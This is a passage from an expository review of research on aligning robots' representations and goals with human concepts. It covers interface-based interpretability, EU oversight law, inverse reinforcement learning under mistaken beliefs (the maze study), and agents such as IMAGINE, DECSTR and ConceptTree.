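VLAs have since made it much easier to build the instruction half of this interface, because they accept ordinary English. But a policy that turns "bring me the coffee" into joint movements has no built-in way to explain why it went round the laptop. The instruction may also have little effect. π0.5 completed most of the tasks in one group even when the instruction was left blank.

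The argument supports compatibility with human knowledge only at the interface between agents and people. Kambhampati and colleagues say so, and consider it an open question whether AI systems need symbols for their own reasoning.

### Judging the result

Bobu and colleagues start from the fact that people are the final judges of what a robot does. They say the robot's representation should be complete, free of irrelevant detail, easy to teach and easy to explain. These four requirements are the aims behind the alignment measure described earlier. A robot can't learn a person's true objective if its representation leaves out something she cares about. If the representation includes irrelevant details, the robot may come to rely on one that only coincided with success in training, such as a lamp that was always on.

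The argument behind these requirements runs as follows:

1. People judge a robot's work by their own representation of the task.
2. The demonstrations and corrections that they give the robot depend on the same representation.
3. A robot that lacks part of this representation will fit the demonstrations to what it does represent, and may learn a different task.
4. Therefore, a robot that is to do what people want needs a representation from which it can recover theirs.

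The coffee errand shows how a robot can learn the wrong task from perfect demonstrations. Suppose that a laptop stood in the way in 30% of the recordings, and that the demonstrators always went around it and otherwise took the straight path. If the robot's representation leaves out the laptop, its policy gets the same input in both cases. The policy that best fits the recordings then takes the detour on 30% of trips, whether or not there is a laptop. When there is one, the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard 70% of the time. Reward learning has the same weakness, because the robot has to explain the person's choices using only the features it has. Some researchers go further and argue that a machine can't infer people's values at all unless it shares their concepts.

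A gap in the representation does no harm if the missing aspect never matters. The robot in the example performs perfectly if nobody ever puts a laptop on the desk. Raw camera images, by contrast, leave out very little that the person can see, but a policy trained directly on them can learn to rely on the wrong details. Bobu and colleagues accept that with unlimited time, people could demonstrate the task in every environment for every user, and the robot could learn it without a compatible representation. But they note that in practice, methods that go straight from observations to actions can require thousands of demonstrations per task. The argument therefore depends on how much teaching people have to do, and it becomes weaker as data gets easier to collect.

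Bobu and colleagues found only a few studies that measured how close a robot's representation was to a person's. In one, a representation learned from human demonstrations and automatic training exercises was up to 60% closer to the human representation than raw observations were. In another, representations learned with human supervision were usually closer than those learned without it. The unsupervised ones did significantly worse than raw observations when they failed to separate the relevant features. These results don't show that robots whose representations matched better also did better work.

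Of the four arguments, this one gives the strongest support for requirements on the agent's internal representations, because the robot needs the person's distinctions while it learns. But it shows only that the robot must be able to recover those distinctions. A robot that encodes both "soup can" and "at this spot" meets that condition regardless of which one guides its arm.

### Working as a team

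Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, asked what people need in order to work together and then applied the answer to machines. The partners must agree, often tacitly, that they intend to work together. They must be able to predict one another and to redirect one another. They must also maintain common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. For machines, this leads to an argument about prediction and control:

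1. In joint work, people plan their own actions around what their partner will do next.
2. Conditions change, so people must also be able to redirect their partner.
3. People can predict and redirect an agent only if it makes its aims and upcoming actions obvious to them.
4. Therefore, an agent that works jointly with people has to make these things obvious.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already reduced the design requirements to a similar pair. Users should be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to step in.

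The evidence comes largely from aviation. Klein and colleagues report that highly automated flight management systems often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They add that when ice forms on a wing, automation can compensate for the uneven lift without any sign to the crew, who may not notice the trouble until the system is near the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues say this general problem has contributed to several accidents and incidents.

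People can predict some machines that reveal nothing about their aims, such as a factory arm that repeats one path all day, and a stop button is enough to redirect the arm crudely. The case for interpretable goals is stronger for agents that adapt. Klein and colleagues call it ironic that making agents more adaptable might also make them less predictable, and a robot that learned its policy from data is more like the adaptable agent than the factory arm. However, signaling intentions takes time and attention, and alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late.

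For much of this, readable behaviour is enough. The person at the desk can keep her elbow out of the way if the arm's movement shows which side of the laptop it will pass. But Klein and colleagues also say agents must be able to negotiate goals, and that requires an interface. If she says the coffee should go on the shelf instead, the robot has to be able to change its goal or tell her that the shelf is out of reach. The agent must also be able to model its partners' intentions, for instance to notice that someone is having trouble. It therefore needs some internal description of people, but the argument leaves open what form it takes.

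### From a shared interface to shared internals

None of these arguments shows that an agent must use human representations internally. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as that an interface may not accurately reflect what happens inside the agent, or that features shared with people may generalise better to new situations.

An interface can give wrong explanations because its concept classifiers make mistakes, and a mistake becomes more likely as an explanation uses more concepts. If an explanation uses three concepts, and the classifier for each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are right in only about 86% of explanations. Better classifiers would reduce this error, but an explanation that describes the scene correctly can still be wrong about why the arm moved.

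This is a good reason to want concepts that engineers can find in the activations and compare with the report, but a weaker reason to demand human categories throughout. The owner can also test a report without examining the activations. If the robot explains that it went around the laptop because the mug was open, she can put a lid on the mug and see whether the robot now takes the straight path. Shared categories would not guarantee true reports either, since a robot could plan its route based on the laptop and output an explanation about the lamp.

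The premise about generalisation bears more directly on what the agent uses. Bobu and colleagues say that a representation aligned with people's *may* help a robot learn tasks in a way that carries over to new settings. In their survey, human-specified features made learning more robust and reduced the data needed, but only when they were the right features. The wrong ones could degrade the robot's performance. In the vision research described earlier, models with middling alignment needed more data to generalise than models with very high or very low alignment, so moving an agent part of the way towards human categories could make it worse.

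Whether the premise is true probably depends on the part of the task, and the case for human categories is much stronger for goals than for the control of movement. When someone asks a robot to clear away the dirty cups, the robot has to apply her idea of "dirty" in each new kitchen, and it will make mistakes wherever its own category differs from hers. But its grip on a cup depends on friction and the distribution of weight, whether or not she has ever thought about them.

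Philosophers have long argued that language, which people developed to communicate, came to shape how they think. Kambhampati and colleagues raise the possibility in a footnote that the same could happen to machines, which might remove the distinction between an external interface and internal reasoning. They present this as an open question, so it can't serve as a premise yet.

### Objections

People cooperate with dogs, and with strangers, without being able to read their minds. A shepherd can send a dog round a flock with a whistle without knowing how the dog represents sheep. This is a sound objection to the claim that cooperation always requires shared internals, but it weakens the four arguments less, because the shepherd can read the dog's movements and redirect it with a small set of commands. A handler can still misunderstand what her dog has learned. It may respond to her posture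 instead of the spoken word, and she may find out only when she gives the command with her back turned.

Even strangers can coordinate by following shared rules. Klein and colleagues give the example of drivers on a highway, who each want a safe journey and rely on the others to follow the rules of the road. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car may not follow the usual rules. Organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. Robots could benefit from both rules and warnings, for instance by keeping to marked lanes and signalling when they leave them.

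People can often work out what a human colleague, even a stranger, is thinking by asking what they would think in the same position. Klein and colleagues say that this doesn't usually work with machines. They also doubt that explicit procedures will be enough on their own. A rule about lanes, for example, doesn't tell people whether a robot has noticed a child's glass on the edge of the table.

One objection is that thorough testing might make interpretability unnecessary. This is convincing for a narrow task in a fixed setting. People use lifts without knowing how the controller represents floors, and Klein and colleagues observe that people readily entrust tasks to simple, deterministic mechanisms that are transparent by design.

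It is harder to sustain for a robot that works in many homes. Suppose it completes 1,000 test errands without spilling anything. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean a spill about every two and a half weeks at 20 errands a day. That figure holds only if the homes resemble the test sites. If the can of soup never moves in the test kitchen, the tests would not reveal that a robot fetches whatever stands in the usual spot. Reliability also doesn't solve coordination. In the icing example, the automation works as designed until it reaches its limits, and the crew are still unprepared. But a better warning might be enough there, so the reply supports readable behaviour and interfaces more than shared internals.

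*Human categories may reduce performance.* Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that systems that learn their own representations often outperform those that use human-designed ones. Some of the most capable systems may even use concepts that people have no words for. This objection would be very strong if compatibility with human knowledge meant limiting a robot to a handwritten list of features.

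An interface avoids most of this drawback because the agent can keep making decisions with its own representation while a separate symbolic model explains them, although the explanations are then approximate. Requiring that people can recover their concepts from the internal representation is more demanding, but the agent may still keep other information alongside those concepts. Only a requirement to decide solely by human categories would prevent the agent from using better ones.

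The human effort required is harder to avoid. Bobu and colleagues conclude from their survey that more structure improves alignment but always requires more work from people, whether they collect data, write features or design training exercises. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest sharing the effort of teaching everyday concepts such as "cup" across all the systems that use them. This helps less with specialised vocabulary, because each field has to collect its own examples.

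### What EU law requires

The law could be a separate reason to make agents interpretable, since manufacturers must comply with it even if the philosophical arguments fail. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available.

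As worded, this last duty doesn't extend to internal representations. A VLA outputs movement commands, which an overseer will normally interpret by watching the arm or reading a display. The interpretation tools could include a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, but the article mentions tools only as something to take into account and doesn't require any particular kind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes understanding the system and interpreting its outputs as things that the oversight personnel should be able to do. A lawyer might still argue that nobody can detect anomalies in some systems without looking inside them, but good displays and tests could be enough for many robots.

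Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

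Article 14 won't apply directly to many robots even after the later date, because the amendment moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation health and safety requirements that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that is high-risk only because it is machinery will therefore be subject to whatever version of the oversight duty the Commission writes into that regulation.

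The Machinery Regulation has a provision that comes closer than Article 14 to addressing interpretable goals, because it covers why a machine will act. In the wording reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, manufacturers must, where relevant, adapt machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy to communicate their planned actions comprehensibly to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, published by the federation of European ergonomics societies (FEES). The duty concerns the interface, however, so a manufacturer could plausibly satisfy it with an explanation system that runs alongside the policy and never reads its activations.

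## How different concepts lead to mistaken goals

A robot that infers a person's goals from her actions can get them wrong even if its own representation leaves nothing out. She may be acting on a simpler picture of the scene than the robot has, and the robot may then assume she decided against something she never noticed. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that machines therefore have to align their concepts with people's before they can align their values. In their opening example, a pedestrian stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about bike lanes may conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him.

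People can misjudge one another in the same way. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, note that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult could both want fair shares of juice and still quarrel over the glasses. An adult who didn't know how the child judges amounts might think the child is greedy, and every request for the taller glass would seem to confirm it.

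### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse of reinforcement learning. It starts with someone's behaviour over time and searches for a reward that would explain it.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL together with a branch of economics that independently arrived at similar mathematics. In one of its examples, economists wanted to predict the effect of lowering Denmark's tax on new cars, but the tax had long been very high, so they had little past variation to learn from. They inferred buyers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under a lower one. Reward learning is meant to help robots cope with new situations in the same way. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers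 inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Let ζ stand for the observed behaviour, a list of situations *s* and the actions *a* that the person took in them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is pursuing the reward *R* is

*P*(*R* | ζ) = *P*(ζ | *R*) · *P*(*R*) / *P*(ζ), with *P*(ζ | *R*) = ∏ π<sub>*R*,*T*</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>)

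*T* is the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next situation after an action. For instance, someone who walks into a wall stays where she is. π<sub>*R*,*T*</sub> is the policy of a person who wants *R*, knows *T* and usually chooses well. Here the machine infers the person's goal, in much the same way as Dragan and Srinivasa's observer reasons about a robot's hand.

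Several rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, doubling every number in a reward leaves the best route unchanged. The observer therefore relies partly on *P*(*R*), its prior beliefs about the reward. The formula also contains only one *T*, so the observer assumes that the person understands completely and correctly how the world works. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists relax this assumption by supposing that the person sees things the researcher can't, which makes sensible choices look partly random to the researcher. In the bike lane example, the observer instead knows something the person doesn't.

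### The version of a problem that people plan with

A construal is the simplified version of a problem that a person plans with. According to a theory that Mark Ho, one of the authors of the 2023 paper, developed with others, people choose construals by weighing how good a plan each one leads to against the effort of keeping it in mind. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, write this as

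value of a construal = actual value of the plan it leads to − number of objects in it

Their example is a driver who wants to overtake a car while a second car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Suppose that a plan that ignores the passing lane is worth 50 on average, because it sometimes ends in a crash, and that a plan that accounts for both moving cars is worth 90. Each car included in a construal lowers its score by 1. A construal with only the car ahead therefore scores 49, one with both moving cars scores 88, and one with all three scores 87, so the driver does best to leave out the parked car.

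That omission is harmless, but others aren't. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a driver from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may habitually ignore it. The Californian plans as if the road were dry. In the notation of the 2023 paper, she plans with a construed transition function *T̃*, although the car moves according to *T*.

Rane and colleagues therefore have the observer infer both unknowns together:

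*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) = *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) · *P*(*R*, *T̃*) / *P*(ζ)

The likelihood has the same form as before, except that the policy is now π<sub>*R*,*T̃*</sub>, the behaviour of someone who wants *R* and believes *T̃*. Summing the probabilities over all construals gives the observer's belief about the reward alone.

### The maze study

Rane and colleagues imagined a woman, Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast food restaurant, and an onlooker concludes that she prefers it.

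The study represents the city as a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and three-by-three blue blocks. Dark blue squares stop movement, but some blocks have a light blue notch that lets a walker through. The four kinds of simulated demonstrator differ in whether they use the notches or treat every block as solid, and in whether they prefer the pink or the yellow goal. Each walks through three grids. In one grid, all of them can reach the pink goal, and in the other two, the only way to reach it is through a notch.

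The demonstrator who prefers pink but overlooks the notches goes to pink in the open grid and to yellow in the two enclosed ones. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a walker has a 0.95 probability of heading for the goal she prefers if both seem reachable, or for the only one that seems reachable. The four hypotheses then predict the demonstrator's three choices as follows.

| Hypothesis | Pink in the open grid | Yellow in one enclosed grid | Yellow in the other | Product |
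|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees notches, prefers pink | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0024 |
| Sees notches, prefers yellow | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0451 |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8574 |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0451 |

A reward-only observer assumes that everyone sees the notches, so it compares only the top two rows. If it initially considers them equally likely, it gives "prefers pink" a probability of 0.0024 / (0.0024 + 0.0451), or about 0.05. A joint observer that initially considers all four rows equally likely reaches the opposite conclusion from the same walk, giving "prefers pink" a probability of (0.0024 + 0.8574) / 0.95, or about 0.90.

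The joint observer's success depends on its prior beliefs and on which grids it sees. If it starts with only a 5% chance that a walker overlooks notches, its final probability for pink is exactly one half. If it never sees the open grid, it gives pink a probability of only about one third, because a walker who prefers yellow would also go to yellow twice. The open grid matters because the walker's choice there doesn't depend on whether she has noticed the notches.

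The models in the study behaved like these two observers. Both models did well when the demonstrator used the notches. For the demonstrator who overlooked the notches and preferred pink, the reward-only model confidently chose yellow and the joint model chose pink.

Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people replays of the same walks and asked them whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether she preferred pink.

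| Demonstrator | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Sees notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Sees notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | 70% |

Across the four cases, people's judgments about the reward correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Only the higher correlation was statistically significant (*p* = 0.029, against 0.242), but each correlation is based on four data points, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The last row of the table is more informative because the models' predictions differ there. In that case, 70% of people agreed with the joint model, far more than guessing would produce, while 30% made the reward-only model's mistake.

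The instructions also made the task easier by warning participants that the notches were hard to see and that a goal might seem out of reach to somebody who wasn't paying attention to the notches. The study therefore shows that people can take another person's construal into account once they know what that person might have missed, but not that they would think of the possibility themselves.

### How large the error can be

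Rane and colleagues also give a formula for the harm that a reward-only observer can do. Let *v*<sub>joint</sub> and *v*<sub>reward-only</sub> be the total rewards that the policies learned by the two methods earn on the real task. Then

|*v*<sub>joint</sub> − *v*<sub>reward-only</sub>| ≤ γ · *R*<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)² · *d*(*T*, *T̃*)

With discount γ, a reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest size of a single step's reward, positive or negative. The distance *d* is the sum of the absolute differences between the true outcome probabilities and the person's, for the action whose outcome she misjudges most. It ranges from 0 to 2, and it is 2 if she considers what actually happens impossible, as when she mistakes a notch for a wall.

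With γ at 0.9 and *R*<sub>max</sub> at 1, the bound for one overlooked notch is 0.9 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. But every policy earns between −10 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, so two policies can never differ by more than 20. The bound is therefore true but uninformative here, and it drops below 20 only if *d* is less than about 0.22. It still shows that the risk grows with the stakes, the task's time horizon, and how badly the person misjudges the world.

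The formula comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020). *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* covers demonstrators who act in a world with different dynamics from the learner's, as when an autonomous car learns from demonstrations in a car that handles differently. Alice plans with a mistaken map but walks through the real city, so the theorem doesn't directly cover her.

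A small example in the same paper gives a better idea of how large the loss can be. One action leads the learner to a good state for ever, but leads the demonstrator to a bad one. A learner that ignores this difference mistakes the bad state for the goal and goes there. Viano and colleagues calculate its loss as γ / (1 − γ) · *d*, which is 18 with the numbers above, a tenth of the bound but nine tenths of the worst possible loss.

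In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that small misjudgments can also matter. They measure how differently two rewards rank all possible policies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that if the observer is wrong about the transition function by any amount, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

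The proof relies on rewards whose terms cancel out. Suppose the observer thinks a mug slips in 10% of grasps, and a candidate reward adds 1,000 points for each firm grasp and subtracts 9,000 for each slip. These terms average 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 9,000 = 0 points per grasp, so they don't change the behaviour the observer expects. If the mug really slips in 11% of grasps, the same terms average −100 points per grasp.

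This is compatible with the bound from Viano and colleagues, which shrinks to zero as the misjudgment does. They ask how well the learned policy performs in the learner's own environment, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward is right. A robot could do well in the kitchen where it learned and still have inferred a goal that would mislead it elsewhere. Skalse and Abate's result is a worst case, and they note that ruling out strange rewards in advance may avoid it. The maze study does this by allowing only two preferences.

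### What has to be aligned

In the maze study, the joint model keeps the correct map, including the notches, and represents the walker's construal as one hypothesis about what she believes. A robot built on this principle must be able to represent a person's concepts, but it can plan its own movements using different ones. The study therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that a machine must share people's concepts.

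It is also debatable whether the study is about concepts. Alice knows what an unlocked building is but is wrong about which ones are unlocked. The Californian driver has the concept of ice but doesn't attend to it. A child who judges juice by the height of the glass lacks the adult's concept of volume. The formula represents all three with the same *T̃*, and the difference may not matter when inferring a goal. But it does matter for what the robot should do next, since a single sentence would correct Alice's mistake, while the child needs to learn a new concept.

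A reward-only observer goes wrong in just one of the four cases, the one in which the walker's blind spot hides the goal she prefers. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), which also puts the alignment of representations before the alignment of values, accepts that current methods of training on human preferences work where people and machine already tacitly share a representation. The prerequisite of shared concepts is therefore often met without anyone arranging it. The danger is that a reward-only method gives no warning when it isn't met. The reward-only model's confidence in the wrong goal was as high as it would have been in the right one.

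### Listing what a person might have missed

Rane and colleagues knew in advance that a walker might overlook the notches, so they gave the joint model two construals to choose from. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list would not be enough. In a kitchen with 20 objects, each of which a person may or may not be taking into account, there are 2<sup>20</sup> construals, or about a million. This count leaves out cases where the person groups the objects differently, for example by counting a rinsed cup as clean. A robot can avoid some of the guesswork by asking people which features they care about.

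A larger list creates another difficulty, because a sufficiently odd belief can explain any behaviour. Someone who walks past the bakery may dislike it, think it is closed, or not recognise it as a bakery. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't learn both a person's reward and her way of choosing from the same data just by preferring the simplest explanation of the two together. Learning both therefore requires further assumptions about which mistakes people are likely to make. It also requires situations, like the open grid, in which a mistake would make no difference.

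Banerjee, Ho and colleagues supply such assumptions for driving. They describe a driver by a few weights for how strongly she tends to notice or ignore each kind of object. In a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, they simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated each driver's weights from 125 trips. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers plan around parked cars whatever their habits, which makes this habit hard to infer from their behaviour.

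They also tested whether IRL could predict behavior well from a wrong explanation. Their simulated driver tended to ignore ice and crossed two icy patches about equally often. They gave the IRL method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how random and far-sighted the driver was. The best-fitting model still crossed mainly the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible reward might have done better, but at least in this case, no plausible-looking preference for ice could reproduce the effect of not noticing it.

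Banerjee and colleagues then moved to ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, and recovered the attention weights of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each. Only the other vehicles followed recorded human trajectories. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers assumed that a driver attends to one other vehicle at a time, so a scene with 15 vehicles has 15 construals instead of 32,768. Their method infers what a driver overlooks when the reward is already known, and they leave inferring both together to future work.

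### Mistaken beliefs and moving bodies

Researchers have made more progress on joint inference when the person is mistaken about a fact, usually where an object is. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents a person's belief as probabilities for where each object is, updates them as she looks into containers, and infers this belief together with her goal. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) applies the idea to a real robot. The robot compares its own estimate of where objects are with its estimate of where the person thinks they are, and a language model picks out the differences that matter for her task so that the robot can tell her about them.

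The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) also has to decide whether to step in, and it says nothing about a false belief until the belief causes a problem. When David can't find his apple because he is looking in the wrong places, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. A reward-only observer might have concluded that David was interested in the places he searched. But David and the robot agree on what an apple and a refrigerator are, so these systems deal with the simplest kind of mismatch.

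Other work reduces the need for handwritten lists. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically proposes a model of the person's mind and adjusts it to the question being asked. Earlier methods mostly chose from a fixed set of goals, but *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) expresses a demonstrator's intent as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and rules about order. Both approaches let an observer consider more hypotheses, so the right one is more likely to be among them, but there are also more wrong ones to rule out.

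The mazes also reduce people to dots. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer a model of a body among physical objects. The system, GenEA, computes a joint probability for goals and plans. It first chooses symbolic actions, such as picking up a block or jumping to a platform, then computes slightly imprecise limb movements, and finally simulates how gravity affects the objects. It treats plans that take less kinetic energy as exponentially more likely.

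In one experiment, 60 people watched an agent act on a pile of blocks and judged which of two structures it meant to build, or saw the finished structure and judged which action had come first. Their answers correlated with GenEA's at 0.88. The correlation was 0.93 when people judged whether someone had rearranged the blocks with one hand or two, and 0.91 when they rated how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms.

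A version of GenEA without the physics simulation matched people's judgments of goals and actions significantly less well. In one block task, for example, lifting out a red block lets the blocks resting on it fall into their final places. An observer with no notion of falling can't see the point of that movement, and so can miss the person's goal. An observer can also miss the goal when the person acting lacks something the observer knows about, as the walker did in the maze.

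GenEA still needs a predefined set of actions and description of the objects, because it can't yet work from images. Shah and colleagues suggest adapting its model of the body to a particular person, including her physical limitations. But it uses the same physics for everyone, so it would infer the wrong goal for a builder who didn't expect the blocks to fall.

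## How agents are built to use human categories

Engineers have two main ways to build human categories into an agent. They can write its goals or its description of the scene in human terms, or they can train its representation on people's judgments about which situations are alike and which they prefer. People can read goals and descriptions written in human terms, but someone has to choose those terms. Training on judgments avoids that choice, but usually produces a list of unlabeled numbers.

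### Goals as sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, an early agent of the first kind. IMAGINE controls a simulated hand in a flat world that contains three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. The hand can grasp objects, make plants grow by bringing them water, and make animals grow by bringing them water or food.

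IMAGINE gets no instructions and no outside reward. After each episode, a simulated caregiver describes what the hand has achieved in sentences such as "grasp red cat", and the agent adopts these sentences as goals. It learns a reward function that outputs 1 if a given sentence is true of a given scene and 0 if it isn't. The caregiver's sentences are the positive examples for that episode, and the other sentences the agent knows are the negative ones. The agent also uses this reward function to train a policy for making a chosen sentence true.

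IMAGINE invents further goals by swapping words. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Only about 45% of the goals it invents are achievable, and it wastes some effort on impossible ones, such as growing furniture. Even so, practising invented goals helps it achieve goals that the caregiver never mentioned. When Colas and colleagues tested the agent on achievable goals of this kind, it succeeded 76% of the time if it could invent goals and 51% if it couldn't. For example, the caregiver never said that plants could grow. At first the agent brought them food as often as water, as it would for an animal. Its reward function rewarded only water, so it gradually switched to water once it began to practise.

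A person can read the agent's current goal as a sentence and give the agent new goals by describing what she sees. However, the reward function determines what counts as achieving a goal. If it had learned to accept any red animal as a "red cat", the agent could chase a red dog while its stated goal was "grasp red cat". The person could correct this only by giving more descriptions.

The method also depends on a very thorough caregiver. If the caregiver leaves out a true sentence, the agent wrongly treats it as a negative example, and real people rarely describe everything that happened. When the caregiver gave just one true and one false sentence per episode, the agent that invented goals did no better than one that invented none but heard full descriptions. Colas and colleagues also gave the agent each object's type, colour, size and position, so it didn't have to recognise objects in images.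 The policy processed the scene object by object, and a version that processed the whole scene at once succeeded on only 15% of the unmentioned goals. Part of IMAGINE's success therefore comes from its designers building in a human way of dividing the world into objects.

### Goals as spatial relations

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes DECSTR, an agent that learns to act before it learns any language. DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm that moves three coloured blocks. Its designers gave it two predicates, "close" and "above", which are relations that either hold between two blocks or don't. Three pairs of blocks can be close, and there are six ordered pairs in which one block can be above the other, so nine yes-or-no values describe any arrangement. Only 35 of the 512 combinations of these values are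 physically possible.

A goal is one of these arrangements, and the agent rewards itself when all nine values match. It chooses among arrangements it has already come across and sorts them into five groups by when it discovered them. The probability of practising a group is proportional to

(1 − *C*) · |*LP*|

where *C* is its recent success rate on the group and *LP* is how much that rate has changed. Suppose there were only two groups. In one, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and has improved by 5 points, which gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. In the other, it succeeds 30% of the time and has improved by 20 points, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It would then spend about 97% of its practice on the harder group.

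DECSTR learns language afterwards, from a simulated partner that describes one change in each of 5,000 episodes, using 102 possible sentences such as "get red above green". A separate network learns from these descriptions to propose arrangements that fit a sentence and the current scene. On average, about 17 arrangements fit a sentence, so if one attempt fails, the agent can try another. It can also follow instructions joined by "and", by choosing an arrangement that fits both sentences, or negated by "not", by choosing one that doesn't fit the sentence. DECSTR carried out 89% of single instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five attempts.

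Akakzia and colleagues also tested whether the goals had to be in human terms by building a version whose goals were target coordinates for each block. It mastered all 35 arrangements faster, reaching 95% success after 708,000 episodes compared with DECSTR's 1,238,000. But when given a sentence, its goal-proposing network found at most 6% of the coordinate targets that fitted, and none if the sentence was new to it, while DECSTR's network found at least 90% in every test. In this small world, the agent learned the movements more slowly with human predicates but connected them to instructions far more easily.

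A person can read DECSTR's goal as nine plain statements and change it with a sentence, but can't express anything outside its two predicates, "close" and "above". An agent with only these predicates couldn't represent "mug upright" as a goal, even if it stacked mugs well. The description also has a fixed length, and the number of values needed to list every relation grows quickly with the number of blocks, reaching 135 for ten blocks. Although the goal is readable, the policy that pursues it is an ordinary neural network that also takes in exact positions and speeds, and nothing requires it to organise these as people do.

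### Acting from named concepts alone

A concept-bottleneck policy describes the scene in human terms. One part predicts the values of a list of named concepts from the observation, *c* = *g*(*o*), and another part chooses the action from those values alone, *a* = *f*(*c*). Anything in the observation that affects the action therefore has to pass through the concept values, whereas a robot that only writes out its reasoning might move for reasons it didn't write down.

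Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, built such a policy for real robots that carry out long household tasks, such as heating bread or making coffee. The robot has a fixed set of skills, and the policy decides which one to use next. They build it as follows:

1. A language model reads the task description and proposes a list of concepts, mainly states of objects and spatial relations.
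2. A vision-language model, such as GPT-5.1, looks at each training picture and answers yes or no for every concept.
3. A fixed vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small trained layer turns these into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Training pushes the scores towards the yes-or-no answers.
4. A decision tree learns from an expert's choices which skill to use. Each branching point compares one concept's score with a threshold.

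The large models aren't needed once training ends. When the robot heats bread, the tree might check whether the bread is inside the oven, then whether the door is closed, and select "close the door" if the bread is in and the door is open. The robot may need different skills for the same picture at different points in a task, so the tree can also use the concept scores from the previous step.

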